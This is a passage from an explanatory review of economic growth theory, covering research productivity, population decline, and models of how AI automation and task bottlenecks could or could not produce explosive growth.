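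A more basic disagreement is about φ. Early models by Paul Romer and others set it at one, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth. In these models, which economists call fully endogenous, a policy that permanently increases research also permanently increases growth, and population sets no ceiling on it. The simplest version implies that US growth should have risen many times over as research expanded, but it did not. Later versions assume that a larger economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues studied single crops, diseases and firms largely to test this idea, and found falling research productivity in nearly all of them.

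Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, tested both kinds of theory against US data from 1953 to 2018. The results were evidence against fully endogenous growth and consistent with semi-endogenous growth. In a 2017 version of the paper, Kruse-Andersen forecast that growth in output per worker would settle between zero and 1.1 percent a year, which is close to the range implied by Jones's accounting and the migration studies.

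*R&D Policy and Schumpeterian Growth* uses data on US manufacturing and reaches the opposite conclusion. Tax credits for research were associated with faster growth that seemed to last, as fully endogenous growth theory predicts, but direct subsidies raised growth only briefly.

A lasting effect on growth is hard to distinguish from one that fades slowly. Jones considers an economy in which more research has raised the growth rate of ideas from 1 to 2 percent a year. Half of the extra growth disappears in 14 years if ideas get harder to find as quickly as they seem to in the whole economy, but it takes 203 years if they get harder to find as slowly as in the chip industry. No available data could distinguish the slower fade from a permanent effect.

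Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, question whether slow growth shows that ideas are scarce. They matched patents to census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021 so they could study how research leads to ideas separately from how ideas lead to growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 percent more on research typically obtained 2.6 percent more patents, and by the 2010s it obtained 4.8 percent more.

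The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Around 1980, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster over five years had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. In the 2010s, the difference was 3.7 points. Growth from other causes weakened after the early 2000s. Fort and colleagues suggest that ideas may be spreading less easily between firms, perhaps because the largest companies keep competitors from using them.

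Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are only some of an economy's ideas. A constant number of patents per researcher is also not enough to keep growth steady, because each new patent adds a smaller percentage to a larger stock. Still, their results make it less likely that a shortage of ideas explains the whole slowdown. Part of the limit may be how well the economy puts new ideas to use.

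Ando, Bessen and Wang, in *The rising returns to R&D*, found a similar pattern in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. Research added more to a firm's output than it used to, but rivals' research also became more effective and made the firm's discoveries obsolete sooner. A firm can earn a good return by overtaking a competitor even if the economy gains much less.

These studies all agree that the United States does far more research than it once did but isn't growing faster. Raising growth takes more researchers if ideas are scarce, but if the problem is how ideas spread, better competition policy might raise growth with the researchers the country already has, though only until the backlog of unused ideas ran out.

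### Remedies that rely on people

In semi-endogenous growth theory, income per person in the long run rises in proportion to the number of researchers raised to a power that Jones puts at one third. Doubling the number of researchers therefore eventually makes people about 26 percent richer, but it does not raise the long-run growth rate. Most of the remedies economists propose do not raise it either.

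| Change | What it raises | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Three to seven times as many researchers, as China, India and other countries develop | Level of income | 44 to 91 percent in the long run; 0.2 to 0.4 points of growth a year for a century |
| No barriers to women becoming inventors in the US | Level of income | Up to 0.3 points of growth a year for a century |
| Twice the research effort, through more spending | Level of income | 26 percent in the long run |
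| Population growth one point faster, for good | Lasting growth rate | About 0.3 points a year |

The number of researchers could grow a lot. By official figures, the world has fewer than 10 million, or one or two for every thousand people. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, but until recently few people in either country had the chance to do advanced research. China produced almost no doctorates in science and engineering in 1978, but by 2010 it produced 25 percent more than the United States. The estimate of 0.2 to 0.4 points assumes that half of the long-run gain arrives within a century.

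Women made up less than 3 percent of US inventors in 1976 and still less than 12 percent in 2016. The estimate of up to 0.3 points a year comes from a study of patents by the economist Jean-Felix Brouillette. Other groups could also contribute more. Children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, but girls, children from poor neighbourhoods and children of some races have less contact with inventors, even when their maths scores are as good as other children's.

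If the estimates for developing countries and for women are both correct and do not overlap, together they add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. That is close to what the rising share of people in research has contributed since the 1950s, so these changes are more likely to postpone a slowdown than to lift growth far above 2 percent.

More research spending would probably be worthwhile even though its effect on growth fades. Jones cites a study of research tax credits across US states that put the return to society at about 50 percent a year. However, more funding does not by itself increase the number of scientists, and some of it would go into higher pay for existing ones.

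Immigration helps the frontier when it lets people do research they could not have done at home. A scientist who moves between two well-equipped laboratories benefits the new country without adding much to the world's research effort. The migration studies imply that a region whose population grows by 10 percent ends up with income per person 7 to 13 percent higher. Some of that gain may come at the expense of other regions, and the studies do not measure the effect on world growth. Moving the world's existing talent to better places is also a one-time gain.

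A permanently higher birth rate is the only remedy here that raises the long-run growth rate, but only weakly. With a ratio of one third, the population would have to grow by 6 percent a year to sustain 2 percent annual growth in income per person. That is about three times as fast as world population grew at its peak in the 1960s.

### What happens if the population shrinks

But birth rates are falling. A population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. The United Nations estimated in 2019 that the average for 2015–2020 was 1.7 in high-income countries, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. The world average was still 2.5, but it had halved since the 1960s. China's population has been falling since 2022.

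*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) shows that a shrinking population is much worse for growth than a stable one. If the population stays constant, people keep adding ideas and income per person rises without limit, though ever more slowly. If the population keeps shrinking, each generation adds so much less than the one before that the stock of ideas never passes a fixed level. Income per person then levels off while the population falls towards zero, which Jones calls the "Empty Planet" outcome.

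Jones calculates how far income per person would rise if ideas are now growing by 1 percent a year and the population starts to shrink by 1 percent a year. In the semi-endogenous model, income per person levels off 60 to 90 percent above where it started. An economy growing by 2 percent a year gains that much in about 24 to 33 years. Income also levels off in fully endogenous models, since growth in them also depends on researchers, but at 170 percent above where it started. In the semi-endogenous model, ideas take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to their final level.

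Population decline could keep incomes growing by leaving more machines and buildings for each person, but only if the population shrank faster than capital wears out. Capital loses at least 3 to 5 percent of its value a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent, so people would still have to replace most of the capital they inherit.

Waiting to act could make decline harder to reverse. When Jones lets parents in the model choose how many children to have, a society that adopts the best policy early enough returns to lasting growth in both population and income, but one that waits too long can stay trapped in decline even after adopting it.

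Birth rates may recover without any policy. Some economists expect them to rise as women's position improves, and groups with large families, such as ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, make up a growing share of some populations. If machines could do research, the supply of new ideas would no longer depend on population. Without one of these changes, the ceiling on frontier growth would eventually fall to zero as the population declined.

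## Growth models in which machines can replace workers

Standard theory predicts slow growth because investment can multiply machines but not workers. If machines could do all the work, the same theory implies that growth could, but need not, be much faster. Growth would then be limited by how fast machines are built, which depends on how much people save and on how cheap and productive the machines are. Plausible values for these factors give growth rates from 3 percent a year to more than 30 percent.

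### Growth with a fixed workforce

Robert Solow and Trevor Swan separately published the usual starting point in 1956. *The Solow-Swan model of economic growth*, an introduction for readers interested in AI, calls it the benchmark model of mainstream economics. In its simplest version, people save a constant share of output, s, and invest it in new capital. A constant share of the existing capital, δ (delta), wears out each year. Capital therefore grows at the rate:

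g_K = s(Y/K) − δ

Y/K is annual output per dollar of capital. Suppose people save and invest 20 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and Y/K is 0.35. Investment is then 7 percent of the capital stock. Replacing worn-out capital takes 5 points of that, so the capital stock grows by 2 percent a year. If total factor productivity grows by 1.4 percent a year and the workforce is constant, output also grows by 2 percent, and the economy can keep growing at this rate indefinitely.

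Now suppose people start saving 40 percent. Capital growth rises to 9 percent and output growth to about 4 percent. Each new machine has fewer workers to run it, so output grows more slowly than capital and Y/K falls. Once Y/K has halved to 17.5 cents, investment is again 7 percent of the capital stock and growth is back at 2 percent. The economy ends up about 35 percent richer than it would have been, but grows no faster. If technology stopped improving, growth would fall to zero, and all investment would go into replacing worn-out machines.

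### When machines do all the work

Suppose instead that a firm can buy a machine to do any job. A delivery company that expands can then buy machines to drive its new vans. Doubling capital also doubles the workforce, so output doubles and Y/K stays constant. The equation for growth is the same as before, but the growth rate no longer falls as capital accumulates.

In their review of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) interpret Y/K in such an economy as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The growth rate depends on that number and on the share of output that people reinvest. These examples all assume that 5 percent of capital wears out each year and that technology does not improve.

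| Share of output saved | Output per dollar of capital | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.40 | 3% | 23 years |
| 40% | $0.40 | 11% | 7 years |
| 20% | $1.00 | 15% | 5 years |
| 40% | $1.00 | 35% | 2.3 years |

In the first row, machines have replaced every worker, yet the economy grows no faster than the world economy does now. Full replacement removes the limit set by human labour, but growth still depends on saving and on how productive the machines are. In these examples, growth exceeds 30 percent only when saving is high and the machines are very productive.

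Full automation could raise or lower the saving rate. Today, people who live mainly on wages save less than people who live mainly on income from capital. In a fully automated economy, nearly all income would go to the owners of capital, which could raise the saving rate. The rate could fall if, for example, retired people owned most of the capital and spent what it earned.

We can also estimate the productivity of the machines from what industries use today. *The AI Industrial Explosion* does this with official input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It finds that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double roughly every year if it had the mix of industries that would grow fastest. In the simple model, an economy with a Y/K of 1 comes close to doubling in a year only if people reinvest everything and consume nothing. We should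 therefore treat the estimate as a maximum for current methods rather than the likely growth of an economy that also serves consumers. New methods could raise the maximum, since firms chose the current ones when labour was expensive.

### Why growth would rise over time

In the Solow model, an improvement in technology raises output per unit of capital (Y/K) at first. People then invest more, capital per worker rises, and diminishing returns push Y/K back down, so steady technical progress produces steady growth. When machines can replace workers, Y/K stays at its new, higher level. Each improvement therefore raises the growth rate permanently, and steady progress makes growth speed up.

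In the slowest case in the table, if output per dollar of capital rises by 2 percent a year, output at first grows by 5 percent a year, with 3 points from new machines and 2 from better ones. After 35 years, Y/K has doubled to 0.8 and growth is 13 percent. After 70 years, growth is 29 percent. Davidson notes that growth in this kind of model rises without limit, but that output never becomes infinite at a definite date, unlike in models where higher output also produces more ideas.

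Automation may also change which inventions are worth making. While labour is scarce, inventions that make workers more productive tend to be the most profitable. When machines can replace workers, Trammell and Korinek expect the incentive to shift towards improving the machines themselves, which would raise output per unit of capital (Y/K).

If growth starts slow, it still takes a long time to become fast. In the example, a person could work a whole career after full automation without seeing growth of 20 percent. Whether explosive growth could soon follow automation depends on what machine workers would cost.

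### Three ways to reach explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu give three reasons why AI that can do human work might produce growth of 30 percent a year: increasing returns, a rapidly growing AI workforce, and a one-off gain from automating many tasks at once.

#### Increasing returns

If machines can do research as well as production, a larger economy has more ideas and more workers. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the US economy implies that doubling research effort eventually makes the economy about 25 percent more productive. Doubling all the machines, including those that have replaced workers, doubles output. Together they multiply output by 2.5, which is enough to more than double machines and research again, so growth accelerates. Without machine workers, doubling capital and research effort multiplies output by only about 1.5, and growth fades unless the population grows.

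Even when this feedback is strong enough to accelerate growth, it can work slowly. In the formula g = sY^B, where g is the growth rate, Y is output and s is a constant, Erdil and Besiroglu's equations imply a B of about 0.24. Roodman estimated 0.55 from ten thousand years of history. At 0.24, output has to grow about 17-fold before the growth rate doubles. That takes around 70 years if growth starts at 3 percent, but only about 14 if it starts at 15 percent. An initial surge in research might speed this up. Without one, increasing returns matter much more in an economy that is already growing fast.

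#### A rapidly growing AI workforce

The initial speed depends mainly on the price of a machine that does one person's work. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that machine workers combine with other capital just as people do now, and use US figures for output, employment and capital. They leave out technical progress. Their formula gives the following results if people save 20 percent of output and 5 percent of capital wears out each year.

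| Cost of one machine worker | Output per dollar of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $1.50 | 25% |
| $27,000 | $1.00 | 15% |
| $100,000 | $0.40 | 3% |
| $200,000 | $0.25 | 0% |

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate the cost at $15,000. They assume that AI software will be as efficient as the human brain, which they take to perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and that computing costs what it did in 2023. They also ignore wear and tear, and doing so raises growth in the first row from 25 percent to their threshold of 30 percent.

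The estimate depends heavily on how many calculations the brain performs. If the number is ten times higher, a machine worker costs $150,000 and there is almost no growth. How quickly capital wears out matters as much. Erdil and Besiroglu's price for computing assumes that a chip runs for three years, so a workforce made of chips would wear out far faster than factories and offices do. If 30 percent of all capital wore out each year, an economy with $15,000 machine workers and a 20 percent saving rate would not grow at all. They reply that saving 40 percent, as some East Asian countries have done, would bring growth back to 30 percent.

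Many jobs also require a body. An industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000, and if every machine worker needed one, growth would be about 2 percent a year. But robots can work day and night, and one that worked the hours of four people would bring the cost per worker below $30,000 and raise growth to about 14 percent a year.

Falling prices could easily outweigh these problems. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years. In their calculation, a tenfold fall in the cost of a machine worker makes each dollar of capital about five times as productive. But they leave out the rise in chip prices that a rush to build AI workers would cause.

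There would be few AI workers at first. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers; the world has more than 3 billion human workers. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. At that pace, AI workers would match the human workforce in number in roughly seven years.

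A machine can be cheap enough to replace a worker and still too expensive to make the economy grow quickly. On the same US figures, a worker produces about $78,000 a year and capital earns about 8.6 percent, so a firm would gain by paying up to $900,000 for a machine that did one worker's job and lasted as long as other equipment. But at any price above $200,000, growth from building more of the machines would fade, as it does in the Solow model. Widespread replacement of workers would not by itself show that explosive growth was coming.

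Machines may replace workers in this way without first becoming much cheaper. Trammell and Korinek point out that if machines can do all work at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Technical progress would then start to raise the growth rate, though perhaps only after a long time.

#### A one-off gain from fast automation

Output could also jump if machines took over most tasks within a few years, even while people still did the rest. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output rises 100-fold if people keep a tenth of all tasks, machines do the others in practically unlimited quantity, and σ between tasks is 0.5. People move into the remaining tasks, so each gets ten times as much labour, and the abundance of everything else multiplies output by another ten.

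The gain happens once, so its effect on growth depends on how long it takes. A 100-fold rise in output means growth of 58 percent a year if it takes ten years, 26 percent if it takes twenty and under 10 percent if it takes fifty. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly consider this argument weaker than the other two. It assumes almost unlimited machine work, but the computers that existed when they wrote could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. If machines only multiplied the work going into each task by ten, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated.

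#### How confident Erdil and Besiroglu are

Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI arrives that can do nearly all human work, which on their scale means a probability between 33 and 66 percent. They call anything below 20 percent unreasonably low. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, they put the odds that both the automation and the growth happen at perhaps slightly better than even. This is a stronger claim because it also accounts for the possibility that such AI is never built.

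Erdil and Besiroglu also rate nine objections. They give five of them, including regulation and slow automation, a 10 to 33 percent chance each of preventing explosive growth, and the other four a 1 to 10 percent chance each. If the nine were independent, and each had a probability in the middle of its range, the chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth would be only about a quarter. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even because they think the obstacles are linked. If AI is very good at solving problems, it should help overcome many of these obstacles at once. That is plausible for technical obstacles, but less so for regulation, since very capable AI might frighten governments into restricting it.

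### Do the results depend on exact numbers?

Many models produce steady growth only if a parameter has one exact value, which economists call a knife-edge condition. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond argues that the forecasts by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu are a trivial result of such a condition. When machines replace workers, output depends on capital raised to a power α. If α is exactly one, growth is steady. If it is slightly lower, diminishing returns set in and growth eventually fades. If it is slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity.

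Economists have long made this objection to models of ordinary growth. In one such model, from 1962, capital has diminishing returns, but using it also teaches people better methods, and the two effects happen to cancel exactly. Solow said one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Davidson agrees and rejects these models as explanations of the past century.

If machines can fully replace workers, there is a better reason for α to be close to one, because a firm could copy a factory's workers along with its equipment. This reason doesn't depend on unrelated effects cancelling by chance, though it assumes the firm can also copy everything else the factory needs, including land and energy.

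A value of α slightly below one also makes little difference for decades. With machine workers that cost $15,000 each, 20 percent saving, 5 percent depreciation and no technical progress, an economy grows by 25 percent a year if α is exactly one, and is 87 times as large after 20 years. If α is 0.95, growth starts at 24 percent and is still above 18 percent after 20 years, when the economy is 45 times as large. Hammond is right that growth would eventually fade, but the economy could expand enormously first.

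With technical progress, growth need not fade. In the long run it equals the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by 1 − α. Progress of 1 percent a year supports output growth of 1.4 percent if α is 0.3, as in today's economy, 10 percent if α is 0.9, and 20 percent if it is 0.95. Trammell and Korinek use this formula to show that growth could rise more than tenfold even if a fixed input such as land received 5 percent of income. But an economy that started with a Y/K of 0.4 would need more than a century to approach 20 percent growth.

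Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from increasing returns also holds across a wide range of values. In their model, growth accelerates for any α above about 0.68, which means that doubling all the machines must raise output by at least 60 percent. Steady growth requires an exact value.

Hammond doubts the estimate behind that threshold. He expects the return to extra research to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, in which case the 0.68 would rise towards one. He also argues that increasing returns for one firm need not mean increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and its better methods may not help make those. Newer versions of fully endogenous growth theory allow for this by spreading research over more products as the economy grows. Philip Trammell acknowledges in *Second-wave endogenous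 growth models and automation* that work on AI and growth has almost always used semi-endogenous models instead.

This is a good reason to doubt that ideas alone would make growth explode. It is a weaker objection to the argument from a growing AI workforce, which holds even if technology stops improving. Trammell and Korinek find that if technology keeps improving at a constant rate, whatever the reason, machines that can replace workers in production still make growth accelerate.

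Hammond also asks who would buy the output. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, he expects that they would build factories nobody needed and profits would collapse, as with China's empty housing developments. The simple model avoids this problem by assuming that people buy everything firms produce. If people save 20 percent of their income and the economy grows 15 percent a year, consumption has to double every five years. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that raising consumption per person may be harder than adding consumers.

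Moll and Imas show that a Solow model extended to include automation can produce explosive growth with ordinary-looking parameter values, but they list other conditions that must also hold: automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on what machines produce, firms find buyers and invest, cyberattacks using AI do not destroy much of the gain, and AI makes technology advance explosively. The last condition is unnecessary in the simplest case, where cheap enough machines produce rapid growth without any technical progress. The others are harder to dismiss, and none of them depends on whether α is exactly one.

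Hammond expects AI to speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time and not to a sustained 30 percent. So he disagrees with Erdil and Besiroglu partly about how long the fast growth would last. The knife-edge objection defeats any forecast of infinite output, but it doesn't rule out a few decades of very fast growth, which would depend far more on what machine workers cost and how completely they replace people.

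### If machines replace only some labour

Machines may become good but imperfect substitutes for people, which means an elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two that is above one but not infinite. Output can then rise without limit even if the workforce never grows, but it may not rise quickly. Output per dollar of capital still falls as machines accumulate, but toward a minimum above zero. If σ were 2 and capital received 30 percent of income, roughly its share today, that minimum would be 9 percent of the current level. In the United States that is less than 3 cents of output per dollar of capital, far too little to replace the capital that wears out. Growth would again slow to the pace of technological progress until machines became much better or cheaper.

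Machines might also become able to build other machines before they can replace people in consumer services. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines make all capital goods but consumer goods still need labour, with a σ of exactly one. If the stock of machines grew by 15 percent a year and the exponent on capital were 0.3, consumption would grow by 4.5 percent a year, and living standards would rise about twice as fast as they do now.

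The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes a way to test whether production is heading in that direction. The method traces each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain and measures how much ends up paying for capital and how much for labour. If machines were close to building themselves, labour's share would be close to zero in the industries that make them. In a September 2025 revision of their review, Trammell and Korinek report little sign of this in the supply chains for robots and computers.

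They also conclude from past studies that σ between capital and labour is currently no higher than one. If it stays below one, the tasks that people still do limit output however many machines there are. Jones and Tonetti find that, in this case, automation accelerates growth only slowly.

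## Why a few unautomated tasks can hold growth down

Machines could do most kinds of work almost for free without making the economy much richer, if people still had to do the rest. This is the strongest case for expecting human bottlenecks to survive rapid progress in AI. It depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, being well below one, so that the unautomated tasks limit growth. Charles Jones gives an example from research, where computers can invert matrices very quickly but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

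### A model made of tasks

In the task-based model of Jones and Tonetti, output requires many tasks, and either machines or people can do each one. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task. A combine harvester, for example, can replace dozens of farm workers at threshing and produce the same grain. But it is hard to substitute one task for another, so a farm can't make up for unplanted seed by ploughing more.

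Firms give a task to machines once machines become cheaper than workers. At the moment of the switch, machines and workers cost the same, so switching saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today would probably be only slightly better than one in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer.

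Making machines better at tasks they already do adds less and less to growth. Once threshing is nearly free, for example, cutting its cost further saves almost nothing. For growth to continue, machines have to take over more tasks.

### Making part of the economy infinitely productive

An extreme case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Let M be the output of that group and N the output of all other tasks. Total output Y is then given by:

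Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a M^((σ−1)/σ) + b N^((σ−1)/σ)

The weights a and b reflect how important each group is. The equation is easiest to follow when σ is 0.5, because every exponent is then −1:

1/Y = a/M + b/N

The terms add up like the times for each leg of a parcel's journey. If the parcel spends a third of its time in the air, even a plane that arrived instantly would cut the total time by only a third. Better planes can therefore raise the parcel's average speed by at most 50 percent.

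If firms compete, the group's share of GDP, s, equals the share of the sum that a/M makes up. When M becomes infinite, a/M falls to zero and 1/Y shrinks to (1−s) of its former size, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s). For any σ below one, the same steps give:

new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| What becomes infinitely productive | Gain at σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
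|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2 percent of GDP) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| A third of GDP | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of GDP | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Unlimited free software would make the United States only about 2 percent richer at a σ of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti use half of what workers earn, or a third of GDP, as a rough figure for all the work that someone could do remotely with a computer. Jones's published essay uses half of the economy's inputs instead. Conversable Economist reports a 19 percent gain from that calculation, which matches a σ of 0.2.

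The formula holds the amount of every other task fixed, as if everyone whose job was automated stopped working. Suppose instead that they move into other jobs that also account for a third of GDP, and do them as well as the people already there. The gain from automating the first third then rises from 19 to 48 percent at a σ of 0.3, and from 50 to 100 percent at 0.5. Erdil and Besiroglu allow for such moves, which is why output rises 100-fold in their example of fast automation, rather than the tenfold this formula would give. Extra investment in the remaining tasks would also add to the gain. The gain would still be finite, but the figures in the table are closer to a minimum than to a forecast.

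### How easily one task can replace another

These results depend heavily on σ. If a third of GDP became infinitely productive, output would rise by 19 percent at a σ of 0.3 and by 158 percent at 0.7.

Economists have few direct measurements of σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which nearly always find a σ below one. A review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3. Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. σ between tasks should be lower than these estimates. When wages rise, firms automate some tasks, and the studies count this as substitution even though no task has replaced another.

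Computers provide a separate test of whether σ is above one. If it were, income should have shifted towards the owners of computers as computing became cheaper. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but it has since fallen to 3.0 percent. And if σ were one or more, making a single task infinitely productive would make output infinite. Computers have brought arithmetic close to infinite productivity, yet growth has kept to its usual pace.

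This is good evidence that σ is below one in today's economy, but much weaker evidence about an economy with very capable AI. The studies mostly cover modest changes in wages and equipment prices, and σ might be quite different after a very large change. They also come from a period when each machine could do only a few jobs.

The value of σ also depends on how broadly we define a task. Nothing can replace communication, but email replaced many letters without anyone automating mail delivery. So a job that machines cannot do is not always a weak link, because machines may meet the same need another way.

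### What automation contributed to past growth

Jones and Tonetti use the model to explain TFP growth in US private business, which averaged 1.2 percent a year from 1950 to 2023. They estimate that machines replaced people in 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. With a σ of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks should have raised the productivity of labour by 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. By the model's measure, it rose 2.3 percent a year. The difference, about −0.1 percent a year, is the combined contribution of people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity growth.

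Nearly all TFP growth must then have come from machines improving faster than people. Capital received 35 percent of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster (0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1 is about 1.2). This is a minimum if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. They think this assumption is reasonable because tasks that are hard for people, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines.

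They use the same model to find that TFP would hardly have grown after 1950 without further automation. In the March 2026 draft, private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. As better machines made the same few tasks ever cheaper, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. A similar calculation for individual industries from 1987 to 2017 gives a loss of at least 57 percent in car making, 50 percent in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computers.

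The weakest part of this work is the estimate of how fast automation happened. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports, to list 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. Its answers imply that machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. We have no good way to check these answers, particularly for the 1950s. In their January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti called this step the key "weak link" in their results and warned that the numbers could change.

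If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation would then explain 1.2 points of the 2.3 percent rise in labour productivity. The remaining 1.1 points, which could come from better workers or other improvements, would be enough to account for almost all TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti give no estimate of the growth lost by freezing automation in this case.

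The result is also sensitive to σ. Freezing automation in 1950 would have cut TFP growth by 57 percent if σ is 0.1. If σ is 0.5, it would have cut growth by 134 percent, which means productivity would have fallen.

It is unclear how to define automation's contribution to past growth. By one definition it is zero, because switching a task to machines saves nothing at the moment of the switch. A summary of a February 2026 seminar, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts the contribution at around half of past growth. Growth plausibly required machines to take over more and more tasks, but the precise percentages deserve little confidence.

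### Simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Research gets harder at the pace Bloom and colleagues estimated. Jones and Tonetti also assume that people become 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose by introspection.

In one simulation in the March 2026 draft, AI continues the past pattern of automation in private business, and growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In another simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Output then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always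 need people.

The calendar dates in the fast simulation are misleading because it starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, and the US economy has grown much more slowly than that since then. The result is better read as time elapsed after machines everywhere start to improve like computers. It would take about 20 years from that point to reach 10 percent growth and nearly 40 to reach the explosion.

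The results have changed from version to version. In the January draft, the gain in income by 2060 was 19 percent, and growth eventually rose to at least 5 percent a year in every simulation. Jones's slides from May have almost the same slow case as the March draft, but growth in their "Moore's Law Everywhere" case is faster, starting at 4.7 percent and reaching 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical response to the paper, reports that a newer version had lowered σ from 0.3 to 0.2 by July. It dates the 13 percent growth to 2040.

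Very fast growth is possible even in the slow case, but only in the distant future. Suppose people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Long-run growth in income per person is then:

g = Φn / (1−Φ)

Here n is population growth and Φ (capital phi) measures how strongly higher output leads, through research and investment, to still higher output. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 in the slow case and assume population growth of 1 percent a year, which gives long-run growth of 19 percent, though the economy would take a very long time to reach that rate. If the population stopped growing, the same formula would give zero growth. If Φ were above one, growth would explode even with a constant population, and in the fast case Φ is about 2. The slow-case estimate depends on automation rates from ChatGPT, so it is not reliable enough to distinguish 0.95 from 1.05.

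### If people always keep some tasks

Long-run growth depends on whether machines eventually do the last few tasks. If they do, output depends only on machines and growth explodes, as in the fully automated models.

If machines can never do some tasks, say 5 percent of them, total output stays finite however productive the machines become, and growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, which is a quarter of the present growth rate.

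The economy could still become much richer before a permanent human bottleneck slowed growth. In the March draft, people now do 19 percent of tasks. If that share fell to 5 percent, each task still done by people would have almost four times as much labour. With a σ of 0.3 and unlimited machine work on everything else, output per person would rise about 8.5-fold, assuming that people are equally good at all the tasks they do. If that rise took 30 years, growth would average 7.4 percent a year, well above 2 percent.

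In the remaining case, people always do some tasks, but their share shrinks towards zero. Growth can then stay steady, according to Hoover Institution (2025) slides on models of this kind, because a constant number of workers concentrates on ever fewer tasks, so the labour available for each one keeps rising. If people's share of tasks falls by about 2 percent a year, halving every 35 years, and σ is 0.3, this alone supports growth of about 2.9 percent a year. Workers can still earn two-thirds of GDP even as their share of tasks shrinks, because the tasks they still do are scarce and essential.

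Nobody will be able to tell soon which of these cases is true. In the slow simulation, all three give nearly identical growth for the next 75 years.

### Could AI remove the weak links sooner?

Much of the disagreement about growth is over how soon machines will be able to do the remaining jobs. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will probably keep some of these jobs, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on, and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor accepts that weak links will remain, but predicts that most will be things like energy rather than human labour.

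Faster automation would greatly raise growth even with a low σ. If firms automated 20 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, about ten times the historical rate, the calculation that gave 2.9 percent growth would give nearly 30 percent for as long as that pace lasted. The supply of machines would have to keep up. After ten years, people would be doing only 2 or 3 percent of all tasks.

Bayesian Investor bases its forecast on the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and argues that physical work will follow. The historical data cannot rule this out, because they end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could do much general work. But skill at computer tasks is indirect evidence about what robots can do in hospitals and old buildings. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, because people still do most of the world's driving more than 20 years after driverless vehicles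 finished a desert race organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency.

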